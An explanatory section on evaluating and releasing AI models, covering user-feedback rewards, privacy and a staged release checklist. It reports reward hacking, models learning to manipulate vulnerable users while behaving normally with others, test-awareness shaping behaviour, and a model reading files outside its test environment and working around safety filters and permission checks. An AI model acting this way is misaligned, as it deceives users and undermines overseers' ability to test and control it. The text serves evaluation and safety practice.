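Whether users accept a suggestion is a better measure of quality for code completion than for most requests, because programmers usually read a short suggestion and soon find out whether it works. But someone may accept a line and delete it a minute later, or never notice a rare bug. Checking whether the code is still there the next day and whether its tests pass gives a better estimate of quality but takes longer. By contrast, a user who asks for medical advice may never find out that the answer was wrong.

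Meta used a less direct signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). It trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a "love" reaction and combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, love reactions rose by 28%. Meta also reported reward hacking and had to balance the three rewards carefully. The GPT-4o update, described earlier, went wrong in a similar way after OpenAI gave weight to users' ratings.

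### Manipulation and privacy

A model trained on user feedback could learn to manipulate users into giving it better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The models learned harmful ways to get positive ratings, such as encouraging a user's bad habit. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving normally with the rest. Evaluators could easily miss this behavior if they averaged results over all users or tested only with typical ones.

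Williams and colleagues found that using an AI judge to remove manipulative answers from the training data, or mixing in ordinary safety training, helped in some cases but backfired in others, sometimes by teaching subtler manipulation. Their users were simulated, so the results don't show how often this happens in real products. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting the weight given to user approval, leaving it out for subjects such as health, and checking answers to vulnerable users separately.

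Privacy is a concern because conversations may contain medical details, company code or information about someone who never used the assistant. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a message, and a language model can sometimes reproduce rare passages from its training data. It is also hard to remove one person's data from a model after training.

Companies handle user data mainly through consent rules and limits on how long they store it. In 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they didn't. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a third-party reference page.

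Companies may also store data for reasons other than training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, using the model requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the data on their own systems and run automated monitoring there. A privacy notice should separate these purposes, because someone may accept abuse monitoring but refuse to supply training data.

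Hospitals and law firms are among the least likely to consent to sharing their conversations, so live feedback may contain few of the specialist questions for which accuracy matters most. Developers can make up for this by paying experts to write realistic prompts and judge the answers.

### A release checklist

The developer should choose the tests and passing scores before seeing the new model's results, since it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards.

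1. Freeze the model and the tests. The tests should run on the exact version planned for release, with its system prompt and safety filters. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, so testing the model alone would have given a different result. Some tests should use prompts written after training. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to make clear which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

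2. Check whether the model recognizes the tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this influence a choice, in 43% of Anthropic's automated behavior audits. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema argues that Anthropic should also estimate how much this changes the model's behavior, and in which direction. A developer can help by including requests that look like ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from its live products.

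3. Give the model to experts. People who know medicine, law or programming should use it for several days on their own work and report anything that seems wrong, even if no test measures it. Outside testers can also find problems that the company missed. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. The developer should decide in advance who can delay a release because of such a report.

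4. Release in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to paying users over the following days. The length of each stage should depend on how rare a failure the developer wants to detect. If an assistant has a million conversations a day and 1% of them go to the new model, it takes three days to collect the 30,000 conversations needed to check for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone also has to recognize the failure when it occurs.

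5. Monitor real use. The developer should track errors, complaints and needless refusals separately for each important category and language. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean up to 100 cases in every million. Reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations that users have agreed to share, because users complain only about the errors they notice.

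6. Be ready to go back. The old model, its system prompt and its filters should stay available, with enough computing capacity to serve everyone. Sometimes the developer can replace the model for only one kind of request. Claude Fable 5.2 already sends many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and the same method could send questions about drug doses to an older model while the developer repairs the new one. Going back does not undo a purchase that an agent has made or correct advice that a user has followed, so the developer may also need to contact the people affected.
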